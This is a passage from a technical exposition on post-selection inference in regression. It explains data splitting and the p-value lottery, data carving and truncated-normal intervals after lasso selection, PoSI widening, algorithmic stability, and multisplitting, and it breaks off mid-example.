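An analyst cannot observe whether screening held, because the active set S is unknown. But repeated splits can reveal that it failed. If screening holds in all of B splits, every selected set contains S, so S lies inside their intersection:

S ⊆ Ŝ⁽¹⁾ ∩ Ŝ⁽²⁾ ∩ … ∩ Ŝ⁽ᴮ⁾

If the intersection is empty, either there are no active variables or at least one split missed an active variable. In the first case, any variable the analyst found significant is a false positive about the full model. In the second, some of the splits cannot be trusted for claims about the full model, and the analyst does not know which.

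Selection frequencies give a more precise version of this check. Screening holds in a split only if every active variable is selected, so the share of splits where it holds cannot exceed the selection frequency of any active variable. Suppose the three highest frequencies are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. If at least three variables are active, at least one of them has a frequency of at most 0.60, so screening failed in at least 40% of the splits.

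The same reasoning applies to the Sierra Leone election data, where the randomness came from how cross-validation divided the data. The lasso selected no characteristics in more than a fifth of the divisions. If any of the 48 characteristics is related to a candidate's vote share, screening failed in all of those divisions.

The check can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. If every split selects the number of rooms and none selects floor area, the intersection is not empty, yet screening failed every time. Adding splits can only shrink the intersection, and a single failure among hundreds can empty it. The frequencies show whether such failures were rare or common.

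### The p-value lottery

Even when every split selects the same variables, the p-values can differ widely. Suppose a variable's estimate from the full data is 3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.003. An inference half has a larger standard error, so its estimate is on average only about 3/√2 = 2.1 standard errors from zero. Across random splits of a large data set, this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The p-value is below 0.05 in about 59% of the splits, and in the middle 80% of splits it ranges from 0.0025 to 0.22. If the model contains five variables and the analyst corrects for five tests, the result is significant in only about 26% of the splits.

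*P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* calls this a "p-value lottery", because using a single split amounts to drawing one p-value at random from all those the data could have produced. Unstable selection widens the spread of these p-values, since a variable gets a p-value of 1 whenever it isn't selected. A split that puts the observations that most support a variable in the selection half makes the variable more likely to be selected but leaves weaker evidence for testing it.

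Although the p-values depend on the random split, a variable with no effect in the selected model still gets a p-value below 0.05 in only 5% of cases. Schultheiss and colleagues regard fixing the split as the only way to replicate single-split lasso results, but a fixed split is still arbitrary.

The fairness depends on drawing the split only once. If a variable has no effect but is in the model in every split, an analyst who tries five splits and reports the smallest p-value will get one below 0.05 in about 18% of data sets. The figure rises to about 42% with 20 splits and about 78% with 100. Twenty independent tests would give 64%, so the overlap between splits lowers the false positive rate but does not bring it back to 5%. When a published analysis reports one split and its random seed, readers cannot tell how many seeds the analyst tried.

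### Searching for a split that selects the right model

Analysts may also search through splits for reasons other than significance. In *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data*, Shen, Gregory and Huang (2025) analysed chlamydia tests from 1,371 participants in a US health survey. They wanted to compare ordinary intervals, intervals from data splitting, and intervals from their own method, which adjusts for selection on the full data. A direct comparison required all three to concern the same variables, so they report trying many splits until one selected the same model as the full data. They count this as a considerable drawback of splitting. They add that the selected variables can vary wildly between splits when nearly all the outcomes are the same, as with a rare infection.

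The proof does not apply to a split chosen by this search, because the inference half no longer has the distribution that the proof requires. The researchers used the model selected from the full data to decide whether to accept a split, so their decision depended on the outcomes in the inference half. In effect, all 1,371 participants helped to choose the model, and half of them were then used to test it.

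How much this changes the error rate depends on the selection rule. Suppose a noise variable is uncorrelated with the others, and its full-data estimate exceeds the cut-off in absolute value in 5% of samples. In those samples, the analyst redraws the split until the estimate from the selection half also exceeds the cut-off. The 95% interval from the inference half then misses zero about 10% of the time, and more often with a stricter cut-off. Redrawing keeps the error from being even larger, because it tends to move observations that favor selecting the variable out of the inference half.

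In the chlamydia data, the search may have affected a conclusion. For people with a new sexual partner in the past year, the split interval for the effect on the log-odds of infection ran from 0.06 to 2.07, which just excludes zero. The interval from Shen and colleagues' method ran from −0.16 to 1.77. They disclosed the search and used the split only to compare methods, but the first interval cannot be assumed to have 95% coverage.

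### Is conditional validity enough?

Statisticians disagree about whether it matters that another split would have led to another model. One tradition holds that, once the analyst knows which model the procedure selected, only the samples that lead to that model are relevant for judging the estimate. Leeb and Pötscher give this as their reason for studying the distribution conditional on the selected model. On this view, someone who selected {A} needs only an interval that is right 95% of the time among analyses that select {A}, because analyses that select {B} concern a different question.

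Neufeld and colleagues defend this view with a policy example. A government tries several programmes, adopts the one with the best results, and wants to know that programme's effect, even if another trial would have favoured a different one. Coverage averaged over all selections can be misleading in this situation. In their simulation with one truly effective candidate, 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction had 98.3% coverage overall, but only 81.1% when a wrong candidate was selected. The government would then have adopted an inferior programme and been too confident about its effect. Data splitting keeps its coverage in both cases, if there are enough observations of each programme to divide. *Post-Model-Selection Inference* goes further and raises the question of why splitting isn't the default.

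*P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* takes the opposite view, that dependence on an arbitrary split is unsatisfactory in itself because the results are not reproducible. The random split contains no information about genes or house prices, yet it can determine whether a paper reports an effect. Two researchers with the same data and method can reach different conclusions, and nothing in the data favours either conclusion.

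Which view is more persuasive depends on how the analyst uses the result. The government in the example has committed to one programme, so a valid interval for that programme is enough. But when a geneticist reports that certain genes influence a trait, readers will take this as a claim about the full model. That claim needs screening as well as a valid interval, and it is hard to defend if most other splits would have selected different genes.

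On either view, data splitting widens the interval: one computed from half of the data is about 41% wider than one computed from all of it. Splitting also uses the selection half only to choose variables and discards the other information in it.

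## Data carving: reusing the data that made the selection

Splitting discards information such as how far each selected variable's estimate passed the cut-off. Data carving uses this information by having the analyst select variables on one part of the data and then test them on all of it, with p-values that account for the selection.

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) derives the method from the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". The method therefore limits the selective type I error, which is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, counting only the samples in which the analyst tests it. Suppose that many research groups each estimate one effect with a standard error of 1, and test it only if the estimate exceeds 1 in absolute value. The usual cut-off of 1.96 rejects 5% of all true null hypotheses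 but 16% of those that the groups test. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 reduces the 16% to 5%. If every group in a field limits its own selective error in this way, the error rate across the field is also limited in the long run, without coordination between groups.

### An estimate that must pass a threshold

The simplest case has one estimate, Z, with a standard error of 1, which the analyst reports only if it exceeds 2. If the true effect is zero, this happens in 2.3% of samples. Within those samples Z follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the bell curve to the right of 2, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The one-sided p-value for a reported estimate z is therefore

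P(Z ≥ z | Z > 2) = P(Z ≥ z) / P(Z > 2)

For z = 2.1 this is 0.0179/0.0228, or 0.79. The corrected 95% interval contains every effect size for which z would fall outside the top and bottom 2.5% of the truncated distribution.

| Estimate | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.79 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −34.8 to 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −5.0 to 4.3 |
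| 3 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |

The correction hardly matters when the estimate is far above the threshold, but an estimate just above it provides little information about the effect. If the true effect were −10, almost no estimates would exceed the threshold of 2, but the few that did would average about 2.08. If it were −20, they would average about 2.05. An estimate of 2.1 is compatible with both effects, so the interval must include both.

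### Why splitting wastes evidence

Suppose the analyst has two independent measurements of the effect, Y₁ and Y₂, each with a standard error of 1, and tests the effect only if Y₁ exceeds 2. Splitting tests the effect with Y₂ alone. Carving compares the total Y₁ + Y₂ with its distribution among samples in which Y₁ exceeds 2. If Y₁ is 3.5 and Y₂ is 1.5, splitting gives a p-value of 0.067 and carving gives 0.007. An ordinary test of the total would give 0.0002, which is too small because the test ignores the selection.

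Splitting conditions on Y₁ = 3.5, which discards all the evidence in Y₁. Carving conditions only on the selection event, Y₁ > 2.

Fithian and colleagues prove that tests based on splitting are nearly always inadmissible in a broad class of models that includes normal linear regression. A test is inadmissible if another test with the same error limit detects effects at least as often whatever their true size, and more often for some sizes. In the example, all the evidence about the effect that remains after selection is in the total, so the pairs (3.5, 1.5) and (3, 2), which have the same total, are equally informative. Splitting gives them different p-values, 0.067 and 0.023, because its result depends partly on how noise divided the total. This dependence reduces its power.

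Carving sometimes gives a larger p-value than splitting. If Y₁ is 2.05 and Y₂ is again 1.5, splitting still gives 0.067 but carving gives 0.13, because a sizeable effect would usually have put Y₁ further above the threshold. Carving's advantage appears over many samples. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) uses a similar two-measurement example, in which carving rejects more often than splitting at the same selective error. When the true effect is far above the threshold, carving has nearly twice as much evidence as splitting.

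### From the lasso to a truncated normal distribution

For the lasso, the selection event involves many variables at once. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, showed that it still has a simple form. They write the lasso with half the sum of squared errors, which only rescales λ. Let rᵢ be the residual, the part of observation i's outcome that the lasso fit leaves unexplained. At the lasso solution, each variable satisfies one of two conditions:

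- For a selected variable with sign sⱼ (+1 or −1), Σᵢ Xᵢⱼrᵢ = λsⱼ.
- For an excluded variable, Σᵢ Xᵢⱼrᵢ lies between −λ and λ.

If the selected set and its signs are given, the first condition is a system of linear equations. Solving it expresses the lasso coefficients, and therefore the residuals, as weighted sums of the outcomes plus constants. The selected coefficients must have the stated signs and the excluded variables must stay within their limits, so "the lasso selected this set with these signs" becomes a list of linear inequalities:

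AY ≤ b

Here Y is the list of all outcomes, and A and b depend only on the candidate variables, λ, the set and the signs. For two uncorrelated variables and the earlier cut-off of 0.5, the event "X₁ selected with a positive sign, X₂ excluded" consists of the three inequalities z₁ > 0.5, z₂ < 0.5 and z₂ > −0.5. In general, the inequalities define a flat-sided region called a polyhedron.

To test one coefficient, Lee and colleagues separate the outcomes into two independent components, the coefficient's least-squares estimate in the selected model and a remainder, which they hold fixed. As the estimate varies, the outcomes move along a straight line that enters the polyhedron at one value of the estimate, V⁻, and leaves it at another, V⁺. The estimate therefore has a normal distribution truncated to the range from V⁻ to V⁺, which gives the p-value and interval as in the single-estimate example.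 If the errors are normal with known variance, the interval contains the submodel coefficient in exactly 95% of the samples that lead to this set and these signs.

Lee and colleagues' version uses all the data for selection, while carving applies the same inequalities only to the part used for selection. They tested their version on a diabetes data set, where the lasso kept body mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements, S3 and S5. For the strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones, and so narrower than those from splitting. S3 was significant before the correction but not after it.

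### Instability that does not widen the interval

The corrected interval can be narrow even when the choice of variable was nearly random. Schultheiss and colleagues point out that the inequalities that exclude the other variables are independent of the estimates in the selected model, so the analyst only has to account for the inequalities for the selected variables' signs when testing.

Suppose again that X₁ and X₂ are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and that there are 100 observations and a cut-off of 0.5. If the lasso keeps X₁ alone and its estimate is 1, the truncation point of 0.5 is five standard errors below the estimate, so the corrected interval is practically the ordinary one, 0.80 to 1.20. But in about one sample in seven the lasso keeps X₂ alone, and the analyst would typically report an equally narrow interval for X₂. Each interval is valid for its own submodel,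 but a reader can't tell from either one that another sample could have led to the other variable.

When the lasso selects a variable with a weak effect, the estimate tends to lie close to the cut-off, so the corrected interval is long. Conditioning on the selection event therefore reveals instability caused by weak effects but not by interchangeable variables.

### Saturated and selected models

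A close competitor does matter if the analyst keeps only the variable with the largest estimate. Fithian and colleagues give an example with two uncorrelated variables whose estimates are 2.9 and 2.5, each with a standard error of 1. The analyst keeps the first, and its p-value depends on what the analyst assumes about the variable left out.

The saturated model assumes nothing about the excluded variable's effect, so its test holds the second estimate fixed at 2.5 to be valid for any effect. The p-value is the share of noise estimates beyond 2.5 in absolute value that are also beyond 2.9, which is 0.30. The selected model assumes that the excluded variable has no effect. A competitor that is pure noise would rarely reach 2.5, so a winning estimate of 2.9 is unusual, and the p-value is 0.007.

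The extra power depends on screening. Suppose the first variable has no effect and the second has an effect of 3. In the few samples where the first variable is selected instead, the selected-model test at the 5% level wrongly rejects about 26% of the time, while the saturated test's error rate stays at 5%. The saturated test is also easier to compute, because it needs only a one-dimensional truncated normal distribution, whereas the selected-model test generally requires simulation. The two tests coincide if the lasso used all the data and the analyst conditions on the signs, but they differ if the analyst holds some data out.

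Inference under the saturated model is valid only for the submodel's coefficients, which can differ greatly from those in the full model. In *TwinPoSI*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) simulated a data set with 303 variables in which X₁ had a full-model coefficient of 1. The lasso kept 45 variables, including X₁, but missed 61 variables that had weak effects and were correlated with X₁. In the resulting submodel, the coefficient of X₁ was −0.60. A confidence interval entirely below zero would have been valid for the submodel, even though the full-model coefficient was positive.

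### Infinite expected length

In the single-estimate example, the interval grows rapidly as the estimate approaches the selection threshold. If the estimate lies a small distance d above the threshold, the lower end of the interval is about 3.7/d standard errors below it, which is 37 for d = 0.1 and 370 for d = 0.01. The chance that a selected estimate lands within d of the threshold is proportional to d, so the chance of an interval longer than L is roughly proportional to 1/L. The expected length is therefore infinite, because longer intervals do not become rare quickly enough to offset their length.

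*On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that confidence intervals after lasso selection have infinite expected length, whatever the true coefficients are, if the analyst conditions on the selected set and its signs. Most intervals can still be short, but the upper percentiles of the length grow like 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the percentile as a fraction, so the 99.9th percentile is about ten times the 99th.

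Conditioning on the signs is part of the problem. If the analyst in the single-estimate example reported estimates beyond 2 in either direction and did not condition on the sign, a bound by Kivaranovic and Leeb would limit the interval's length to 7.9 standard errors. But with k selected variables, not conditioning on the signs can mean considering up to 2ᵏ sign patterns, which soon becomes too many to compute. Even without this conditioning, the expected length in Kivaranovic and Leeb's lasso simulations was typically still infinite unless the lasso excluded almost all of the variables or almost none.

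### Holding back data or adding noise

Carving avoids these extreme lengths because the held-out data always contribute some evidence. With Y₁ = 2.05 and a threshold of 2, the corrected interval from Y₁ alone runs from about −72 to 2.5. Adding Y₂ = 1.5 gives a carved interval of −0.8 to 2.8. The split interval, which uses only Y₂, is −0.5 to 3.5.

But holding out data makes screening less likely, as it does in data splitting. Fithian and colleagues simulated the trade-off between screening and power with 100 observations of 200 variables, seven of them active. Power in the table is the share of active variables that the tests detected when screening held.

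| Observations used for selection | Screening held | Power of splitting | Power of carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 93% | 99% |
| 75 | 68% | 47% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | no data left | 80% |

Using 75 observations for selection instead of 50 halved the power of splitting but barely reduced the power of carving. Fithian and colleagues consider 75 a good compromise, although screening still failed in about a third of the runs with 75. For claims about the full model, an analyst might prefer to select on all 100 observations and accept the lower power.

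Another remedy is to add random noise before selecting. An estimate near the cut-off then has a reasonable chance of falling on either side, so the selection probability changes gradually instead of jumping from zero to one. *An Exact Sampler for Inference after Polyhedral Model Selection* (2023) describes the resulting distribution as a "soft-truncated" normal. According to Neufeld and colleagues, very little noise is enough to shorten the intervals drastically.

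Both remedies make the selection depend on a random draw. Schultheiss and colleagues note that a single carve can have much the same p-value lottery as a single split, so they repeat carving over many splits.

### A penalty chosen by cross-validation

The truncated normal result requires an exact description of the selection event. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) states it for a lasso with a fixed λ, and Lee and colleagues set λ by a formula in their diabetes example. Many analysts instead choose λ by cross-validation on the same data, and the inequalities AY ≤ b then no longer fully describe the selection. Slightly different outcomes could satisfy all of them for the original λ but lead cross-validation to choose another λ, and so another set of variables. The calculated limits V⁻ and V⁺ do not account for this, so the interval loses its exact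 guarantee.

Data splitting allows any selection rule, whereas conditioning on the selection event requires a rule that the analyst can write down. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) proposes a carving method for selection events that are hard to describe analytically, which could make carving usable with more selection rules.

### Thinning and fission

Data thinning divides the information within each observation instead of dividing the observations into two groups. Suppose that Y is normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The analyst chooses a fraction ε for selection, draws noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

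Y_sel = εY + ζ and Y_inf = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two parts add up to Y. Sharing the variation in Y gives them a covariance of ε(1 − ε)σ², but ζ enters them with opposite signs and cancels this covariance, so the parts are independent. The analyst can select on the first part, then divide the second by 1 − ε to recover the scale of μ and apply ordinary methods to it. This works even for picking the best of many candidates with one observation each, where splitting the rows is impossible.

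Thinning requires knowing the type of distribution and, for normal data, its variance, and it is impossible for yes-or-no outcomes. Data fission covers some of these cases by allowing the two parts to be dependent. The analyst then runs the test on the second part, conditional on the first. The conditional distribution can be difficult to work with, and standard software doesn't handle it. In *Infer-and-widen versus split-and-condition*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) group splitting, thinning, fission and conditioning on the selection event together, separately from methods that widen ordinary intervals.

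Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these methods on regression trees, which sort observations into groups by applying cut-offs to the variables. They simulated 200 observations and computed an interval for the mean of each group. All the corrected methods reached their stated coverage. Selecting with all the data and then conditioning on the selection event gave the best groups but produced very wide intervals when the signal was weak. Splitting sometimes left no test observations in a group, which made the interval infinite, and thinning avoided this problem. For groups of the same quality, adding noise and then conditioning on the selection event gave narrower intervals than either splitting or thinning.

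They also tested the methods on real measurements of gene activity in single cells, sorting the cells into two clusters and then testing 1,000 genes for differences between them. In a mixture of two known cell types, an uncorrected analysis reported differences in 800 genes at the 1% level, and the corrected methods reported between 644 and 714. In cells of a single type, where there should have been few real differences, thinning still gave p-values that were too small, probably because the assumed distribution was wrong. Conditioning on the selection event gave p-values closer to those expected, but it performed much worse after slight changes in how the researchers assembled this set of cells.

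Neufeld and colleagues warn that two scientists who apply thinning or fission to the same cells could find different clusters and so test different hypotheses. Conditioning on the selection event adds no noise, but in this application its results were surprisingly sensitive to the clustering algorithm's random seed.

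## Widening intervals to allow for the selection

Data splitting and data carving keep some of the data out of the selection. An analyst can instead use all the data for both selection and testing, and widen the ordinary intervals to account for the selection. The Bonferroni correction makes this adjustment for a fixed list of tests. Variable selection is harder because each variable has a different coefficient in each submodel.

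### A constant that covers every submodel

An ordinary 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, replace 1.96 with a larger number K, the PoSI constant (for "post-selection inference"). For each variable j in each submodel M, let

t_jM = (estimate − submodel coefficient) / standard error

K is the smallest number for which

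P(the largest |t_jM| over all M and all j in M is at most K) ≥ 95%

With this K, the intervals in all submodels contain their targets simultaneously in at least 95% of samples. The guarantee therefore covers the intervals in the selected submodel, no matter how the analyst chose it. The analyst can run several selection methods, inspect residual plots, or decide afterwards that one of two variables is redundant.

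The earlier house example, with floor area and number of rooms correlated at 0.8, has three submodels with four coefficients in total. If the analyst knows the error variance, K is 2.38, so the intervals are 21% wider than ordinary ones. Splitting the data in half would make them 41% wider.

Each t-statistic measures the distance from the estimate to its own target, so the distribution of the largest one doesn't depend on the unknown coefficients. The analyst can simulate it by generating pure-noise outcomes, computing every t-statistic and recording the largest. The method therefore avoids Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility results, which concern estimating the distribution that a particular selection rule produces, whereas K only has to limit the error under every rule. The error variance used in the standard errors must be estimated from something other than the selected submodel, because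 the selection could distort the estimate. Analysts usually use the full model, which requires more observations than variables.

K is hard to compute because there are so many t-statistics. Each of p variables appears in 2^(p−1) submodels, which gives p × 2^(p−1) t-statistics, or 5,120 for 10 variables and more than 10 million for 20. Berk and colleagues could compute K for up to about 20 variables. An analyst can reduce both K and the work of computing it by limiting the search in advance, for example to submodels with at most five variables.

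K also depends on how correlated the variables are. With 20 uncorrelated variables and a known error variance, it is 3.02. Henry Scheffé's older method, which covers every linear combination of the coefficients, gives an upper limit of 5.60. For large p, K grows like √(2 log p) if the variables are uncorrelated, but it can grow in proportion to √p if they are correlated. Fixing the variable of interest and searching only over control variables doesn't always prevent this faster growth. Berk and colleagues construct an example in which K still grows like 0.64√p.

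For a particular rule such as the lasso, K is usually larger than necessary. But an analyst who practices what Berk and colleagues call "significance hunting", picking the submodel with the most significant coefficient, needs the full K. *Inference post region selection* (2025) notes that the guarantee is tight without assumptions about the selection rule.

Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, prove more generally that intervals that are valid however the submodel is selected must also be valid for all submodels simultaneously. Otherwise, a selection rule could pick the submodels whose intervals miss their targets. They also drop Berk and colleagues' assumptions that the errors are normal with constant variance and that the predictors are fixed.

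Their method avoids searching the submodels. Least-squares estimates depend on the data only through the average product of each variable with the outcome and of each pair of variables. With 20 variables there are 230 such averages, including squares. If all of them are close to their population values, the estimates in every submodel must be close to their targets in a corresponding sense. A limit on the largest error among the averages therefore gives a confidence region for every submodel, with computation that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with p. But the region's sides do not line up with the individual coefficients, so it does not directly provide an interval for each one. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) adapts these regions to a method for estimating treatment effects.

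None of these guarantees requires the selection to be stable.

### Algorithmic stability

In *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, Zrnic and Jordan (2023) widen the intervals more when the selection depends more strongly on the sample. They borrow the idea from differential privacy, which limits how much the output of an analysis can reveal about its data.

Their definition compares the analyst with an oracle that knows the selection rule and the distribution of the data, but has not seen the sample. Let S₀ be the oracle's guess, which may be random. A selection rule is (η, τ, ν)-stable if some oracle exists for which, with probability at least 1 − ν, the sample satisfies

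P(Ŝ is in O, given the sample) ≤ e^η × P(S₀ is in O) + τ

for every collection O of possible selections. The parameter η limits how much more likely the sample can make any selection than it was under the oracle, while τ and ν allow for rare exceptions.

According to the theorem, if the selection is stable, an ordinary interval computed at error level δe^(−η) instead of δ misses its target with probability at most δ + τ + ν. The proof is short when τ and ν are zero. The oracle's guess is independent of the sample, so the interval for the oracle's target misses with probability at most δe^(−η). Replacing the oracle's guess with the analyst's selection multiplies this probability by at most e^η, so the interval for the selected target misses with probability at most δ.

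Suppose an analyst has 100 independent observations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and uses them to choose between two questions. The analyst adds random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1 to the average and picks the first question if the result is positive. In 97.5% of samples, the average lies within 0.224 of its expected value. A shift of this size changes the probability of either choice by a factor of at most e^0.224, or 1.25, so η = 0.224, τ = 0 and ν = 0.025. With δ = 0.025, the corrected level is 0.025/1.25 = 0.020. The interval therefore extends 2.33 standard errors on either side of the estimate and misses the true value at most 5% of the time.

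If the analyst instead used only the first observation to choose, η would be 2.24 and the interval would extend 3.00 standard errors on either side. A single observation varies ten times as much between samples as the average does, so the oracle has more trouble anticipating the choice. When the analyst uses the average, the chance of choosing each question is about the same in nearly every sample, so reusing the data does little harm. Data splitting would need the same interval for both rules because its guarantee does not depend on instability, whereas in this theorem instability determines the error level at which the analyst must compute the interval.

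### The cost of adding noise

The ordinary lasso has no random component, so Zrnic and Jordan add one. Their version starts with every coefficient at zero. At each step it scores every variable, with a positive and a negative sign, by how much it would reduce the prediction error. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and moves the solution part of the way towards the signed variable with the best noisy score. If each step contributes η, k steps contribute at most kη. An analyst who runs several stable methods on the same data can likewise add up their values of η. Adding less noise per step improves the selections but increases η, which widens the intervals. Zrnic and Jordan's bound on the extra prediction error is inversely proportional to the η of each step.

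The table shows how much wider the intervals can get in the earlier problem of picking the largest of 100 estimates. It uses their formula for this problem, with a 5% error limit divided equally between δ and ν. One candidate has a real effect of 4 standard errors and the other 99 have none. Half-widths and noise are in standard errors of the full-data estimates.

| Method | Interval half-width | Standard deviation of noise | Chance of selecting the real effect |
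|---|---|---|---|
| Stable selection, η = 1 | 2.60 | 10.4 | 2% |
| Stable selection, η = 2 | 2.93 | 5.2 | 3% |
| Stable selection, η = 4 | 3.50 | 2.6 | 9% |
| Splitting, 43% of data for selection | 2.60 | none | 55% |
| Bonferroni, all data | 3.48 | none | 91% |

With η = 4, the interval is slightly wider than Bonferroni's and the selection is far worse. If each estimate averages enough observations to divide, splitting the data gives the same width as η = 1 and selects the real effect much more often.

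Zrnic and Jordan report better results from their own simulations, which had stronger effects. One set had 50 observations and 50 to 200 variables. Half of the variables were active, with coefficients averaging 3 to 7 times the standard deviation of the error. Zrnic and Jordan compared the noisy lasso with splitting at equal interval widths. The noisy lasso generally selected a smaller share of false variables, and its advantage grew with η and the strength of the effects. The advantage was larger when most values of each predictor were zero, because a split can then leave out the few informative observations. Their method also works for dependent observations, which an analyst may be unable to divide into independent halves.

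### Algorithmic stability and selection frequency

A rule can be perfectly stable in Zrnic and Jordan's sense even if every variable has a low selection frequency. For example, an oracle can imitate the earlier analyst who drew one of 100 variables at random, so η, τ and ν are all zero, but each variable has a selection frequency of 1%. If the analyst in the table repeated the selection with η = 1 on the same data but with new noise, they would nearly always get a different candidate. Adding noise can therefore narrow the interval while making the finding less reproducible.

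A high selection frequency provides this kind of stability only under strict conditions. If a rule without noise selects the same set in 99% of samples, it is (0, 0, 0.01)-stable, with an oracle that always guesses that set. An interval at the 4% level then misses at most 5% of the time. But the whole set must recur, not just each variable. If the rule selects each of ten variables in 95% of samples, independently of the others, it selects all ten together in only 60%. The same oracle would then give ν = 0.4, which is too large for a useful guarantee. The 99% must also hold for fresh samples, not just for subsamples of one data set.

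### Comparing widening with splitting and conditioning

PoSI and algorithmic stability both centre the interval on the ordinary estimate, which selection has probably pushed away from the true value. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, a revision of their earlier paper. They compared widened intervals with alternatives that used the same selection rule, and worked out the narrowest symmetric interval that would reach the stated coverage. Nobody could compute this interval in practice, because it depends on the true effects.

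| Selection | Alternative | Available widened intervals, compared with the alternative | Ideal widened interval, compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of many estimates, after adding noise | Data fission | Much wider | Wider |
| Predictor most strongly associated with the outcome, after adding noise | Conditioning on the selection | Wider in most settings | Narrower |
| Lasso without added noise | Conditioning, combined with an unconditional interval when the signal is weak | Wider | Narrower |

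The first example had no real effects, and fission gave the narrower interval at every number of candidates and every noise level that Perry and colleagues tried. The second had 100 observations and predictors correlated at 0.5. The third had 100 observations of ten variables, and five of the variables were active in most settings. The widened intervals in the third example came from PoSI and from a newer method that corrects only for the submodels the data make plausible. Better widening methods may exist for the second and third examples, but Perry and colleagues know of none that achieves the ideal width in the second.

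A simpler version of the first example shows why the centre matters. Suppose that 100 candidates have no effect, and the analyst adds normal noise with a standard deviation of one standard error to each estimate, then picks the largest result. The selected candidate's original estimate is too high by about 1.8 standard errors on average. Even if the analyst knew the true effects, a symmetric interval around that estimate would need to extend about 3.05 standard errors either side for 95% coverage. Perry and colleagues' alternative subtracts the noise from the original estimate. As in data thinning, the result is independent of the noisy values used for selection, so the interval has an unbiased centre and needs to extend only 2.77 standard errors either side.

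Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, prove that methods which select hypotheses and then condition on the selection, including data splitting, are never more powerful than the best multiple testing methods for the full set of hypotheses. This seems to favour the opposite approach, but Perry and colleagues see no conflict, because the multiple testing methods may also reject hypotheses that the analyst did not select, and they need not use symmetric intervals around the ordinary estimate.

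## Combining many splits: multisplitting and multicarving

With a single split, the p-value an analyst reports depends on how the data happened to be split. Multisplitting splits the data many times and combines each variable's p-values into one. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* introduced the method for data splitting, and Schultheiss and colleagues extended it to data carving as multicarving. With more splits, the combined p-value depends less on chance, so a second analyst with the same data gets nearly the same result.

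### The algorithm

The analyst runs the single-split procedure B times, typically 50 or 100, with a new random division each time. As before, they multiply each selected variable's p-value by the number of variables in Ŝ, cap the result at 1, and give every other variable a p-value of 1.

Each variable now has B adjusted p-values. The analyst chooses a fraction γ in advance and computes

Q(γ) = (γ-quantile of the B adjusted p-values) / γ

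again replacing results above 1 with 1. The γ-quantile is the smallest of the p-values for which at least a share γ of them are no larger. With γ = 0.5, Q is twice the median. With γ = 0.05 and 20 splits, Q is 20 times the smallest p-value, which is the Bonferroni correction for someone who tries 20 splits and reports the best one.

### Why dividing by γ controls the error

The B p-values come from overlapping halves of the same data, so they depend on each other in complicated ways. The proof works without any description of that dependence.

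Suppose a variable has no effect and its p-value in each split is valid, so that it is at most u with probability at most u. Let π be the share of the B p-values that are at most αγ. Then Q(γ) ≤ α exactly when π ≥ γ. The expected value of π is at most αγ, because the expected share is the average of the individual probabilities, however dependent the p-values are. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its expected value divided by t. Therefore

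P(Q(γ) ≤ α) = P(π ≥ γ) ≤ αγ/γ = α

For γ = 0.5 and α = 5%, a noise variable's p-value is at most 0.025 in no more than 2.5% of splits on average. Therefore, at most 5% of data sets can have a p-value that small in at least half of their splits.

To limit the family-wise error rate, let π instead be the share of splits in which at least one noise variable has an adjusted p-value of at most αγ. If screening holds in a split, multiplying the p-values by the size of Ŝ keeps the probability of this at or below αγ. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

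### Searching for the best quantile

The best γ depends on the data. A variable with moderate p-values in every split does best with a large γ, and one with very small p-values in a few splits does best with a small γ. But an analyst who tries several values and reports the smallest Q(γ) no longer has the 5% guarantee. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* restores it with a correction factor:

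P = (1 − log γ_min) × (smallest Q(γ) for γ between γ_min and 1)

To derive the factor, give each split a score of 1/γ if its p-value is at most αγ, and zero otherwise. The test rejects at a given γ exactly when the average score is at least 1. Searching over γ can at most give every split its own most favourable γ. For a p-value U, that is the smallest γ in the range for which U is at most αγ. The best score is then

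- 1/γ_min if U is below αγ_min,
- α/U if U is between αγ_min and α,
- zero if U is above α.

If U is uniform between 0 and 1, as it is for a noise variable, the first case contributes αγ_min × 1/γ_min = α to the expected score. The second contributes the integral of α/u from αγ_min to α, which is −α log γ_min. By Markov's inequality, the error rate of the search is at most the sum, α(1 − log γ_min). Multiplying the p-value by 1 − log γ_min lowers this bound to α. The factor is 3.996 for the recommended default, γ_min = 0.05, and 2.204 for γ_min = 0.3.

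The analyst can also use the combined p-values to limit the false discovery rate, by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure but comparing the i-th smallest p-value with iq/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p), where q is the desired rate. This threshold omits the usual division by the number of tests because the p-values are already corrected for multiple testing.

### Two variables over ten splits

Suppose that variables A and B have these adjusted p-values over ten splits, sorted by size:

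- A: 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2, 1, 1, 1
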